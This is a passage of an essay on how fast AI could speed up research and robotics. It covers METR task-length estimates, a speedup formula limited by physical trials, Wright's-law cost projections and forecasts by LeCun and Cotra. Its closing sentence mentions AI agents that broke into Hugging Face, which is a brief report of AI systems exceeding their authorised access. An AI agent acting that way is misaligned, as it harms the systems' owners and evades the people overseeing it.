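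The evidence that AI is speeding up research is strongest for software. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI can now automate a major part of AI research and development. It cites METR's estimates of the length of tasks that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

| Year | Model | Length of task |
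|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026, by May | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four or five months. But success half the time is a low standard, and a model that can write the code for an experiment may still choose the wrong one.

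General progress in AI also seems to carry over to robots. DeepMind's robots practise in scenes that a general-purpose model builds, and GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 at controlling the same simulated robot. Better software can evidently make existing robots much more capable.

LeCun answered in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear. He underestimates how fast a single ability can improve, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But his argument is stronger where progress depends on physical equipment.

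### Trials, factories and customers

Suppose a fraction q of the time in a robotics project goes on physical trials that AI can't speed up, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/k)

If trials take 40% of a project's time (an invented figure) and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Engineers can reduce the time trials take by simulating more of them or running more at once, though simulation doesn't yet work well for cloth.

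Running more trials at once takes more robots. *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the future of the robot industry, assumes that costs fall by 20% each time manufacturing volume doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. After d doublings, a robot costs 0.8ᵈ times its original price. Here is what that would mean for a manufacturer that starts with 1,000 robots a year at $100,000 each (again, invented figures):

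| Doublings | Robots a year | Cost of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | about $33,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about $11,000 |
| 15 | about 33 million | about $3,500 |

The first ten doublings of production would take a decade at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. Kokotajlo thinks a wartime-style conversion of car factories could make growth very fast, but the later doublings would need vast numbers of extra motors, batteries and chips, and more factories and mines to supply them. Even if AI could design the factories quickly, they would still take time to build.

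*Android Dreams* also treats fitting robots into real workplaces as no quicker than solving the AI problem. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this, since the Mercedes humanoid was still a proof of concept in November and nearly all the handling tasks in Rivière and Denain's survey were done only in laboratories in February. A robot that could cope with an unfamiliar workplace would need much less integration work, so progress on transfer is probably a better guide to timing than a high score on a familiar task.

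These limits make a robot economy within months hard to believe, but they don't mean it is distant. LeCun has said that world models may take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025), which would mean roughly 2035. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers full self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. Her forecast is much bolder because it includes mines and factories as well as software. But a decade is not long to prepare for machines that can plan in the physical world, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without that ability.
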